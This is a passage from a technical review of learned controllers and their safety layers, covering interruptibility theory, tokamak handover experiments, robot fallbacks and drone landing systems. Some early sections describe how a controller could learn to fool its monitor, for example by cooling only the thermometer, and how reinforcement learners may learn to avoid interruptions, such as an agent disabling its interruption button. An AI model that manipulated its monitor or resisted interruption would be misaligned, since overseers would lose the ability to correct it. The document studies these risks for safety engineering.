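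This is an extreme case because RLIF uses no task reward. But a heavy intervention penalty can have the same effect on a controller that does receive a task reward, just as a heavy crash penalty can teach a car never to move.

A controller might also learn to influence the monitor. Suppose a heating controller runs a pump that can draw cold water past the monitor's thermometer. Cooling only the thermometer would prevent an intervention just as cooling the tank would, so a penalty for interventions would not discourage it. The simulated safety layers in these studies used the plant's true state, so the controllers could not do this. On a real plant, the monitor needs sensors whose readings the learned controller can change only by changing the hazard they measure.

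### Safely interruptible agents

Sometimes a controller should not learn to avoid an intervention, such as when an operator takes over to service a boiler or when control passes to the conventional rules at six every evening. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to keep a learner from adapting to such interruptions.

In their scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the learner's policy with another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition, under which a learner is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns a policy that would be optimal if it were never interrupted again.

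Whether this holds depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s. After each step with reward r, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) over all a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that actually comes next

Suppose the best action in state s′ is worth 10, but half the time an operator interrupts there and takes an action worth 2. Without discounting or rewards along the way, Sarsa learns to value reaching s′ at the average, 6, while Q-learning uses the maximum, 10, whatever the operator does. If a second route avoids the operator and is worth 8, a Sarsa controller takes it, while a Q-learning controller still goes through s′.

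*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests this in a small environment where an agent can take a longer path to a button that disables its interruptions. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning should ignore the button. On-policy methods, such as Sarsa and policy gradient methods (which include PPO), are not safely interruptible by default, although a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

The guarantee for Q-learning has conditions that an interlock does not meet. The learner has to keep trying every action, and the chance of interruption may rise to certainty only gradually, so that the learner still sees what happens without interruptions. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) stresses that the guarantee depends on this rise being slow enough. An interlock trips every time from the first day, so the learner never sees what would have happened without it.

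Q-learning also stops being neutral if the interruption ends the episode and cuts off later rewards or penalties, as the cut-out did in the seven-day heating example. *Enter the Matrix* suggests moving the interrupted agent into a simulation where it keeps collecting reward, so that it never learns of any loss from the interruption.

For most plants, training should penalize the controller only for interventions that reflect its own commands, such as a handover because the tank is overheating. Penalizing scheduled handovers or spurious trips would teach it to avoid harmless conditions.

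### Separate logs and tests without the layer

All of this requires a log that records the proposed and executed commands separately, along with when and why the layer intervened. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) warns that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy, and that leaving interventions out of the record can make assisted success look like the controller's own. In two-dimensional docking, one set of controllers succeeded in 92 per cent of runs, but the layer intervened on 28 per cent of steps.

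The choice of column also affects what the controller learns. Training on the proposed command and the outcome teaches it what happens when it makes that proposal behind the layer, as Oh and colleagues' theorem requires. If the executed command is used instead, the controller learns how the plant responds. Q-learning can use executed commands, but PPO's update assumes that the current policy chose the recorded command. This may be why PPO controllers trained on corrected actions docked in at most 3 per cent of runs, although Hamilton and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of exploration near the limits.

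The number of interventions can fall even if a controller isn't improving. Zhou and colleagues note that someone may have raised the alarm threshold, which hides declining safety. A high number can also be misleading, because filters often intervene before there is any danger. Hamilton and colleagues trained controllers with a speeding penalty but no safety layer. These controllers triggered the fixed-region filter on 135 steps per run, but with the filter off they broke the speed limit on only about one step per run.

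Engineers therefore need to test the controller without its safety layer, in a simulator. The test should count safety violations as well as completed tasks, because a spacecraft can dock just as often while exceeding its speed limit for most of the approach. They also need to repeat the test each time they retrain the controller, because changing only the random seed can produce one that depends on the layer when the previous one didn't.

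## What have tokamak experiments shown?

A tokamak's magnetic fields come partly from coils and partly from an electric current in the plasma, usually a hundred thousand amperes or more. In each run, called a discharge or shot, the current rises, stays level (the flat-top) and then falls in the ramp-down. In a disruption, the plasma loses its confinement. Its heat escapes in about a millisecond, its current then collapses, and the heat and magnetic forces can damage the machine. Many disruptions begin with a vertical displacement. Operators stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma holds its heat better, but once it drifts up or down, it accelerates in that direction unless the coils push it back. On TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, one stretched plasma had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second. At that rate, a displacement of 5 mm becomes 2 cm in one millisecond and 8 cm in two.

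Switching off a water tank's heater soon makes the tank safe, but if a tokamak's coils stop responding, the plasma can hit the wall. A tokamak's safe state is a vessel with no plasma current, and reaching it gently requires active control throughout the ramp-down. Failures are common on experimental machines. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 disruptions in 251 discharges on EXL-50U, a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN, and attributes 77 per cent of the disruptions to vertical displacements.

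### The first handovers on TCV

Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained neural networks in a simulator to command all 19 control coils of the TCV tokamak 10,000 times a second. In each discharge, a conventional controller formed the plasma and held its position and current until a preset time, when the network took over. They called this transfer to the learned controller a "handover" in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022).

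In one test, the learned controller took over from the conventional controller 0.0872 s into the discharge. It raised the current from 110 to 150 kA, stretched the plasma and moved it vertically by 10 cm. It then returned the plasma to its starting shape and lowered the current to 70 kA for a safe shutdown. Typical errors were 0.62 kA in the current and 0.75 cm in the shape. The learned controller therefore handled at least the first part of the ramp-down, and Degrave and colleagues describe no return to the conventional controller.

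The researchers used training to address the limits of the network's competence. The simulator ended an episode with a large negative reward when the plasma crossed an operating limit, such as a maximum coil current. The same method kept the network away from conditions that the simulator represents badly. For example, the power supplies on the TCV tokamak can stick at zero output when a coil's current changes direction. The researchers penalized currents near zero, and the network learned to request larger voltages when it reversed a current. This training makes the network less likely to leave familiar conditions, but it does not detect when the network has done so.

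Degrave and colleagues do not guarantee that their controllers avoid disruptions. They advise adding a simpler fallback controller or an interlock on any tokamak that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption. Tracey, Michi and colleagues later improved the accuracy and shortened the training but kept the same basic experimental design (*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, 2023).

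### Replacing the standard controller on DIII-D

DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, normally uses two control loops for the plasma's shape and position. One adjusts the shape 4,000 times a second through 18 coils, and the other corrects the vertical position 20,000 times a second. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) built a learned controller that can replace the standard shape control mid-discharge. They tested it during the last part of discharges to avoid disturbing other teams' experiments.

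The fast vertical loop stayed on during the first test to help hold the plasma. For the next discharge, shot 201382, the learned controller's turn was lengthened from 0.5 to 3 s, although no training episode had lasted more than 1 s. The fast loop was also switched off 3 s into the discharge. Control was no worse without it and remained steady until the discharge ended. The learned controller's turn ended with the discharge, so no other controller took over.

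Heating power on that shot was higher than in the reference discharge used for training. The plasma's centre stayed on target. However, the network produced 15 per cent less total coil current than in the reference, and the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. A monitor that checked only the centre would not have detected either change.

Subbotin and colleagues trained another controller on a plasma with poor heat confinement and only short bursts of 2 MW heating. It kept control of a better-confined plasma under continuous 7.5 MW heating, though with larger errors that disappeared when the heating stopped. They then changed how they varied the plasma's pressure in training. The new controllers kept the shape within 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the plasma's position.

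Subbotin and colleagues propose that a future power plant treat any condition outside the training range as a failure that activates machine protection. They did not test this rule. Applied strictly, it would probably have ended the 7.5 MW discharge, which the controller was handling, though with reduced accuracy. The rule would suit a power plant better than a research tokamak because a plant would operate in a much narrower range of conditions.

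Other work on DIII-D also started the learned controller at a preset time. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), a network that controls the plasma's rotation took over at 1.5 s, after the ramp-up had finished.

### A learned controller in the wrong phase

Two learned controllers have run on EXL-50U, and they divide the work with conventional control in different ways. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, trained a network to regulate the plasma's current and position through the central coil and five pairs of outer coils. A conventional PID controller controlled the fast coils that stop vertical displacements, because the network could not compute commands quickly enough for them. Discharges lasted up to 650 ms. This arrangement protects against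 the fastest failure without any handover, because the conventional controller is always in charge of that task.

Xing and colleagues gave a different network control of the fast coils for a preset period in more than ten discharges, with the standard control system running before and after. For seven of these discharges, they compared the last 100 ms of standard control with the first 100 ms of learned control. Average position errors were mostly between 1 and 5 mm for both. The learned controller used less voltage in all seven, but it always ran second, so changes in the plasma could explain part of that difference.

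On shot 20177, the network was in control from 550 to 750 ms. For the first 100 ms, the plasma current was nearly level and the plasma stayed close to its target height. The current then began to ramp down, and the plasma drifted away from the target and oscillated more and more. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the plasma and the model used in training. The network stayed in control, with its weights fixed, until the standard system took over again at the preset time of 750 ms.

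The network could not have detected the ramp-down directly, because its only inputs were the vertical displacement and, in one version, the accumulated error. But the control system does measure the plasma current, so a simple rule could have returned command when the current left its flat-top value, at about 650 ms. This handover would have been based on competence without requiring a neural network to estimate its own uncertainty.

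It is unclear whether an earlier handover would have helped. Standard control often leaves vertical oscillations of about 5 cm in EXL-50U's divertor plasmas, which have a magnetic boundary that directs exhaust away from the main plasma. The plasma also moved a long way after the learned controller's turn ended. Xing and colleagues exclude that motion from their assessment of the network, but the standard controller took over a plasma that was already oscillating.

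The reward used in training also put little weight on losing the plasma. At each step it was

r = |Z before| − |Z after|

where Z is the distance from the target height. Apart from discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. An episode ended early if the plasma reached 5 cm, and Xing and colleagues list no extra penalty for this. A plasma that started 1 cm away would therefore score −4 if it reached the limit, and −3.9 if it finished just inside at 4.9 cm. On a real machine, those two outcomes could be the difference between a recoverable displacement and a disruption. Degrave and colleagues' large termination penalty makes that distinction explicit.

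### PACMAN and faulty inputs

Most early learned controllers were separate additions to a tokamak's control system, each with its own software for handling measurements and commands. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe a shared framework called PACMAN, which nine experiments have used. Data pass through four blocks in order:

1. The input block gathers measurements and checks them for faults. It can check whether the calculation of the plasma's shape reached a solution, whether temperatures are above zero and whether the latest reading is too old.
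2. The model block runs the learned models. A model does not run if an essential measurement is missing or faulty.
3. The controller block converts the models' outputs into requests for the actuators. A controller makes no request if one of its inputs or models has an error.
4. The output block checks whether controllers have made conflicting requests. If they have, it sends no command and informs the operators. Otherwise, it limits each command to a fixed range before sending it on.

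The final limits cover gas valves, heating power, the mirrors that aim microwave heating, and the currents in some of the coils. Many of these limits also exist at lower levels of DIII-D's control system, and PACMAN repeats them as an extra precaution. The lower-level software that turns PACMAN's requests into hardware commands can also reject those requests.

One experiment gave reinforcement learning full control of two kinds of heating, within limits. Every 50 ms, one network assessed the plasma and chose which of three others would set the heating power. Control could therefore pass between learned controllers, but the choice depended on the type of plasma, not on how reliable each network was.

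Another experiment used a learned predictor of tearing modes, instabilities that break up the magnetic structure holding the plasma. When the predicted probability rose above 10 per cent, the controller redirected one microwave source to suppress the instability. Above 20 per cent, it redirected a second. The controller also smoothed the probability so that one bad reading would not cause a large change. Redirecting a source does not end the discharge, so the controller can respond at a low threshold, and a false alarm does less harm than an unnecessary abort.

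PACMAN's checks detect broken data more readily than unfamiliar data. A wrong temperature reading would pass the checks given as examples if it was positive and recent. Accurate readings from a plasma unlike any in training would also pass. If the network then gave a mistaken command, it would reach the plasma as long as it was within the fixed limits.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Rothstein and colleagues warn that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, so withholding a command is not always the cautious choice. They do not say what each actuator does when PACMAN sends no command. If an actuator keeps its last setting, that setting still reflects a decision made under earlier conditions.

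Suppose the heating is at 8 MW and the plasma is approaching a pressure limit. One controller requests 4 MW and another 5 MW. PACMAN would treat the requests as a conflict and send neither, so the heating might stay at 8 MW even though either request would have been safer. Rothstein and colleagues call the current rule naive and suggest that a later version could combine requests, with one controller setting a base level and another making small corrections.

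A missing measurement can cause the same problem. If a controller is lowering the heating step by step and a temperature reading becomes too old, the controller stops making requests. The heating may then stay too high for as long as the measurement is missing.

How long a controller can safely do nothing depends on what it controls. Plasma pressure usually changes slowly enough to allow a pause of a few milliseconds, but a fast vertical displacement can develop in less than one. PACMAN was meant to run roughly every 5 to 50 ms, and Rothstein and colleagues consider it unsuitable for controlling vertical displacements. The fast vertical control loop therefore has to keep running whatever happens to the learned controller.

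The PACMAN paper suggests that future versions could respond to errors with a preset ramp-down that shuts the plasma down safely. That would give PACMAN a backup to hand over to, which it now lacks. But starting a ramp-down after every late reading would waste many discharges. It might be more practical to hold the last command briefly and start the ramp-down only if the fault persists. The permitted delay would have to differ between actuators.

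### Predicting a disruption and injecting gas

When a disruption is only milliseconds away, there may be no time for a ramp-down. The usual emergency response is massive gas injection, in which a valve releases gas that makes the plasma radiate its heat in all directions instead of depositing it on a small part of the wall. The gas also makes the current collapse faster, which reduces the forces on the vessel. The injection still ends the discharge in a disruption, though a less damaging one, so a false alarm destroys a plasma that might have survived.

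In *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected a neural network to such a valve. Every millisecond, the network reads eight signals, including the plasma's current, density, radiation and position, and estimates the probability of a disruption from the last 20 ms of data. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the central control system triggers the gas injection. After the system had run for 200 ms, the delay from measurement to command was almost always below 1 ms, and the valve opens fully within another 0.5 ms.

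Over 160 discharges, the system warned of 42 of the 51 disruptions (82.4 per cent) at least 15 ms in advance. It also raised false alarms in 18 of the 109 discharges that did not disrupt (16.5 per cent). About 70 per cent of its alarms were therefore correct, but that share would be much lower on a machine that disrupted less often.

The false-alarm rate had been only 7.2 per cent in an earlier test that mixed shots from different periods in the training and test data. The 160 discharges all came after the training period, so operating conditions may have changed.

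Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the gas injection on shot 14814. The plasma's core temperature fell from about 800 to 150 electronvolts roughly 5 ms after the trigger, and the current began to collapse after about 13 ms. The temperature measurements were 20 ms apart, so the 5 ms delay is approximate. Zhou and colleagues do not state whether the predictor or an operator's preset time triggered the injection. The evidence for prediction and mitigation therefore comes from separate tests, neither of which involved taking command from a learned controller.

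### What counts as a false alarm?

A predictor that warns earlier could trigger a gentler response. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (Bürli, Pau and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor developed for the Joint European Torus in England and proposes using it to switch between control strategies. The researchers tested it on recordings of past discharges, so it never controlled the machine.

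Their better network reads a sequence of measurements. They combined its alarms with a detector for locked modes, which are magnetic disturbances that have stopped rotating with the plasma and often lead to a disruption. They stopped counting an alarm as false if another instability occurred within 200 ms of it. Finally, they required the network's score to stay above the threshold for 200 ms.

| Method | Missed disruptions | False alarms |
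|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 9.5% | 23.3% |
| Network and locked-mode detector | 0% | 23.3% |
| Same, not counting alarms near an instability as false | 0% | 8.2% |
| Same, score must also stay high for 200 ms | 0% | 6.1% |

The largest fall in false alarms came from the change in definition, with no change in the monitor's behaviour. Whether the new definition is reasonable depends on the response to an alarm. If the plasma had a real instability but would have recovered, injecting gas would have wasted the discharge, whereas reducing the heating or switching to a more cautious control strategy might have been appropriate.

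Waiting 200 ms for confirmation would be too slow on EXL-50U when a disruption is 15 ms away, but it can work on a machine where problems develop slowly. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier predictor on DIII-D that gave several hundred milliseconds' warning. They also describe one on J-TEXT, a tokamak in China, that gave about 40 ms of warning on average and closed the fuelling valve when it predicted a disruption from excessive density. Closing the valve removes a cause of the disruption without ending the discharge.

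### Learning to ramp down

With enough warning, a controlled ramp-down is preferable to gas injection, but it carries risks of its own. One is the density limit. Disruptions become more likely as the Greenwald fraction f approaches 1:

f = πa²n / I

Here n is the plasma's density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, a is half its width in metres, and I is its current in millions of amperes. If f is 0.8 at 140 kA and the current falls to 100 kA before the density or width changes, f rises to 1.12. The controller therefore has to lower the current slowly enough for particles to leave the plasma. Changing the plasma's shape too quickly can cause other instabilities.

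Larger machines have the same difficulty. In a high-performance campaign on the Joint European Torus, most disruptions occurred while the discharge was ending. Raising the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of discharges that disrupted from about 20 to 50 per cent.

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, cite these figures as a reason to design ramp-downs more carefully. They trained a model on 311 earlier TCV ramp-downs, plus five incomplete ones from the high-performance plasmas they wanted to control. The model combines physical equations with neural networks and can simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second. They used reinforcement learning with this model to find schedules for the plasma's current, heating and shape that avoided several stability limits. They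 then entered each schedule into TCV's control system by hand, and conventional controllers, rather than a learned one, followed it during the discharge.

The original ramp-down had disrupted at about 80 kA, with 4 kJ of energy still in the plasma. The researchers aimed to reach 40 kA and 0.5 kJ. In nine shots, they first found and corrected an old software fault, then lost a plasma to a vertical displacement. A small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the vertical instability grow about ten times faster than planned.

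They added random errors in this gap to the training simulations. A later shot had similar errors, but its instability grew only slightly faster. The last four shots all brought the current below the target. Two started at 170 kA and the others at 140 kA, although the training data contained no ramp-down from the higher-current scenario. One of the 170 kA shots succeeded despite a failed heating beam and an instability present from the start.

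Across the experiment, the energy left at the end was significantly lower than in the earlier high-performance discharges. The improvement in final current was statistically significant only when Wang and colleagues excluded the two shots used to fix the software. The sample is small, and they warn that changing conditions inside a tokamak can affect such comparisons. They add that the schedules were fairly simple and that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones.

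These results are encouraging for PACMAN's proposed default ramp-down, but the experiments did not test such a ramp-down. The researchers prepared each schedule in advance for a planned ending, whereas an emergency ramp-down would have to start from whatever state the plasma was in when the monitor raised the alarm. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the schedule in real time or choosing one from a stored library, and leave both to future work.

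Such a system would also need more warning than EXL-50U's predictor is designed to guarantee. The ramp-down on shot 20177 lasted at least 100 ms, while the predictor's minimum warning is 15 ms. A practical abort system might start a ramp-down when the warning is early and reserve gas injection for when too little time remains.

### Did any controller give way because of its own limits?

In these experiments, no learned controller or monitor is reported to have triggered a handover after detecting that the controller was outside its competence. The vertical controller on EXL-50U ran until a set time, and the magnetic controller on DIII-D ran until the discharge ended.

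PACMAN comes closest to handing authority back on hardware, but it tests the data and not whether the controller can handle the situation they describe, and no backup controller takes over. Disruption predictors assess the plasma regardless of what is controlling it. They would miss a controller that was performing badly but not yet risking a disruption, and they might end a discharge when returning to conventional control would have been enough.

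More recent work has expanded what learned controllers can do but has not added such a handover. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (October 2026) describes a controller for the Chinese tokamak EAST that can follow many targets for the plasma's shape and current. The controller is for planning discharges offline, so it does not have to hand over control of a real plasma.

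EXL-50U has most of the parts needed to test directly whether an earlier handover helps. Its standard system can resume control in mid-discharge, and its predictor responds in under a millisecond. Researchers could repeat shot 20177, returning control at a preset time in some discharges and as soon as the current leaves its flat-top in others, and then compare the vertical motion afterwards. Repeating the test with different ramp-down times would show whether the flat-top rule works when elapsed time doesn't indicate when to return control.

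## What have robots, aircraft and industrial plants shown?

Like a tokamak, which needs working coils to shut down gently, many robots and aircraft cannot reach a safe state without active control. A drone that cuts its motors falls. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, warns that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall too. The fallback for such machines has to be a skilled manoeuvre, which can itself fail or cause harm.

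### Why stopping can be dangerous

Suppose a four-legged robot weighs 15 kg and carries its body 30 cm above the ground. It is moving sideways at 1 m/s while a rope pulls it the same way with a force of 100 newtons. To stay upright, it has to move the centre of its supporting feet in the direction of the pull by

v · √(z/g) + F · z/(m · g)

where v is the speed, z the body's height, F the force, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *SAC-Loco*, use this formula to train a robot to recover its balance. In the example, the speed requires a shift of 17.5 cm and the pull another 20.4 cm, so the robot has to step about 38 cm sideways. If it locked its joints instead, it would probably topple.

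Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, asked when a two-legged robot can safely make an emergency stop. Their stop keeps the power on and hands control to a learned policy that brings the robot to a standing pose. They recorded a real robot taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it across the room and putting it down, then simulated a stop from many points in the recordings. About 35 per cent of these stops ended in a fall or a collision. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The stopping policy takes no account of the surroundings, so the robot could hit something with its upper body on the way to the standing pose.

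Sun and colleagues trained a monitor to predict which stops would fail. On five new recordings from the real robot, it recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states but only 70.0 per cent of the safe ones. If it were used to trigger stops, it would stop the robot unnecessarily in 30 per cent of safe states. In a separate simulation, higher ground friction lowered the share of unsafe states it recognised from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent. Sun and colleagues explain that with less slipping, an abrupt stop can tip the robot over its own feet.

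A stricter threshold caught over 99 per cent of unsafe states in simulation, but this does not support the paper's claim that it satisfies safety integrity level 2. Level 2 allows less than one failure in 100 demands, and the monitor missed about one unsafe state in 17 on the real recordings. The stricter threshold also misclassified 38 per cent of safe states, and the 99 per cent figure does not include the chance that the stopping policy itself fails.

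When a robot can no longer stop upright, it needs another fallback. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that chooses between stopping upright and a damped fall, in which the joints resist the motion. In simulation, the robot stopped successfully from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states.

### A humanoid with two ways to give up

The most detailed hardware results come from *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which a humanoid robot doing flips had two learned backup policies. The abort policy gives up the flip and tries to land the robot on its feet. The protective-fall policy accepts a fall and tries to protect the robot's head and hands.

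Fifty times a second, one network estimates the chance that the robot will avoid falling over the next second if it continues the flip, and another estimates the same chance for the abort policy. If the flip's chance is 0.2 or lower, the robot switches to the abort policy if that policy's chance is above 0.87, and otherwise goes straight to the protective fall. It can also switch from an abort to a protective fall, but it never returns to the flip.

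Ju and colleagues trained both backups from states that the flip policy had reached under disturbances. They found that training the fall-prediction networks on states where handovers actually happen affected the decisions more than network type, memory length and sensor choice combined.

The table shows the results for simulated front flips with random disturbances.

| Available backups | Completed the flip | Fell | Head hit the ground |
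|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Abort only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Both | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

The alarm lowered the completion rate by 2.5 percentage points, so it interrupted about 4 per cent of the flips the robot would otherwise have completed. Ju and colleagues had set the threshold to allow false alarms in at most 1 per cent of stable runs, but the disturbed runs were harder to judge.

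With both backups, the robot fell much more often than with the abort policy alone. The strict requirement of 0.87 evidently triggered many protective falls when the robot could have landed on its feet. But the head hit the ground in 1.6 per cent of runs instead of 5.0 per cent. This trade-off is worthwhile only if a blow to the head is several times as bad as an ordinary fall.

Ju and colleagues also tried to replace the whole system with one network. When they added damage penalties to the reward for flipping, the resulting controller completed 61.9 per cent of flips, but the robot's head still hit the ground in 24.0 per cent. Networks trained to imitate ideal choices between the three policies did better, though even with the best of them the robot hit its head in 10.1 per cent of runs. They conclude that these networks learned how to fall but not when to give up the flip. For fast motions,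 at least, a damage penalty seems a poor way to teach a controller to hand over control.

The hardware tests used side flips on a different humanoid. Eight of the 13 flips succeeded, and the alarm predicted all five failures without sounding during any success. Eight successes are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a monitor that interrupted 30 per cent of good flips would have about a 6 per cent chance of interrupting none of the eight.

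The researchers then triggered handovers by hand. The abort policy landed the robot on its feet in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall protected the head and hands in 12 of 16. Finally, they tested the automatic system in 18 trials, with the alarm threshold raised from 0.2 to 0.3 to produce more handovers:

| What the robot did | Trials | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Continued the flip | 2 | 2 |
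| Aborted | 10 | 9 |
| Aborted, then made a protective fall | 4 | 3 |
| Went straight to a protective fall | 2 | 1 |

A trial counted as a success if the policy in control at the end achieved its own aim. The handovers worked most of the time on a real robot, but the trials can't show how many were necessary, because the researchers had deliberately made the alarm more sensitive and nobody knows which of the 16 interrupted flips would have succeeded.

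Earlier work on a real humanoid used only a protective fall. According to *SafeFall* (2025), gentle pushes never triggered the fall, and strong pushes reliably did.

### A quadruped that recovers and carries on

The flipping robot gives up its task for good, but a walking robot can often regain its balance and continue. Zhang and colleagues' four-legged robot has one learned policy for following speed commands and yielding to pulls, and another for stepping to recover its balance.

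They trained the switch on the recovery policy's results. Whenever the robot fell under the walking policy in simulation, they saved the states from the 150 time steps before the fall. They restarted the simulator from these states with the recovery policy in control and recorded whether the robot stayed up. A network trained on the outcomes estimates the chance of recovery, so it is a learned version of the recoverable set. The recovery policy takes over when the estimate falls below 0.9, and the walking policy resumes when the estimate rises above 0.9. Because the threshold is the same in both directions, the switch lacks the hysteresis that other designs use against chattering.

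In simulation, they removed parts of the system and measured the share of disturbances that the robot survived.

| Version | Forces up to 300 N | Forces of 300–600 N |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 99.7% | 90.8% |
| Switch at a fixed rate of tilting | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Recovery policy trained without the balance formula | 92.1% | 31.0% |

For moderate forces, a fixed rule that switches when the body tilts faster than 1 radian per second was almost as good as the learned switch. For large forces, the learned switch added 22 percentage points, but training the recovery policy with the balance formula added 60. Improving the recovery policy may therefore help more than improving the switch.

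In tests on the real robot, a person tried to pull it over with a rope. The robot fell five times with each of two comparison controllers, at average peak forces of 120 and 194 newtons. It never fell with Zhang and colleagues' system, but they do not report how many pulls it withstood, how strong those pulls were, or how many switches were unnecessary. In simulation, changing the threshold made little difference for forces below 200 newtons, which suggests that the recovery policy rarely took over unnecessarily.

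Switching in both directions can also protect a robot while it is still learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a real quadruped this way. A recovery policy took over when the learner broke a safety constraint and returned control once no further violations were predicted. The robot's gait became 34 per cent more energy efficient.

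A recovery policy can still make progress toward the goal. The quadruped in *Agile But Safe* (2024) switches to its recovery policy when a learned value function predicts a collision. The robot then looks for a safe speed and direction that still bring it closer to its destination.

### Hazards that no sensor measures

A robot arm has no sensor for sweets that are about to fall out of an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore built a safety layer from camera images. They trained a world model, a network that predicts how the latent representation of the images changes after each command. Its data came from 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 demonstrations in which sweets spilled. A classifier gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if sweets have spilled. The safety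 value of a state is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted state after command a. V is negative if a spill has happened or will happen whatever the robot does. The layer predicts the result of each proposed command and replaces the command if V would be 0.3 or lower. The replacement comes from a safety policy trained to keep V high.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the layer on a real arm with two learned controllers. The strong one had learned from careful demonstrations, while the weak one had learned to lift the bag by its closed end from demonstrations in which the opening was sealed so nothing could fall out. Each controller made 15 successful grasps with the layer and 15 without it.

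Without the layer, the weak controller spilled sweets in 11 of its 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the layer, it spilled sweets four times, and three of those spills were of a single sweet. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The strong controller spilled one sweet in total with the layer and one without it, and the layer did not stop it from finishing the task. The layer also stopped a person steering the arm remotely from jerking the bag upwards.

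In a simulated task, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Over 50 runs, the layer cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 per cent, and the robot completed all the other runs. A comparison method that limits the estimated risk of each action cut the share to 22 per cent only with a threshold so strict that the robot left 70 per cent of runs unfinished.

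The layer kept working when the researchers changed the colour of the bag or the background. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, while the world model could not predict how they would move. Their system had no check for unfamiliar inputs. Monitoring the world model's prediction error might have caught the difference as soon as the bag began to bend.

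*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) does include such a check. Its safety score for a robot arm combines whether the camera can see the object, how well the gripper is placed to grasp it, and how familiar the image is, measured by its Mahalanobis distance from the demonstrations. A learned function predicts the lowest score for the rest of the task. If the prediction falls below zero, the system adjusts the command in the direction that raises it. Ahmed and Begum report that on a real arm, controllers that failed when disturbed succeeded consistently with this correction. They limit that assurance to objects within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their expected positions, so it covers only mild unfamiliarity.

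### Preparing a landing before the alarm

A drone over a city cannot use one fixed fallback, because the nearest flat roof may be on fire or full of people. A large vision-language model can recognise such dangers but may take several seconds to answer. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, deal with the delay by asking the slow questions during normal flight. Their system, FORTRESS, works in three stages:

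1. A vision-language model marks possible landing places in the camera image, which takes about 6 seconds.
2. A language model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature", which takes 4 to 16 seconds. The system then sets a threshold for each danger from descriptions of scenes known to be safe.
3. After an alarm, the system compares nearby objects with the list, which takes about 0.01 seconds, and plans a route to a safe landing place, which takes 1.28 seconds on average.

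A drone flying at 5 m/s would travel over 6 metres during the planning. It therefore needs a safe way to wait, such as hovering, or a stored plan like those in Black-Box Simplex.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe landing plans more than 90 per cent of the time. A comparison method that ignored what objects were chose roofs near fire engines or parties, while one that avoided every object often found no route. When every roof had something unsafe on it, FORTRESS found no plan, so the drone would need another fallback.

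Ganai and colleagues describe one landing by a real drone among model buildings. The drone avoided a burning building, a construction site and a rooftop car park, and landed on a roof garden. They also tested the danger check on images from a real four-legged robot in a room under construction. The best version of the check recognised 82 per cent of unsafe scenes and 98 per cent of safe ones, and could distinguish a ladder from a person standing on one.

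Neither test covered when to hand over control, because FORTRESS relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm. The rate of spurious trips would depend entirely on that monitor.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system has by far the longest operational record of the systems described here, although it protects against mistakes by human pilots, not by a learned controller. Its activation rule compares the predicted path of a pull-up with the terrain and leaves the pilot in control for as long as possible. Air Combat Command lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

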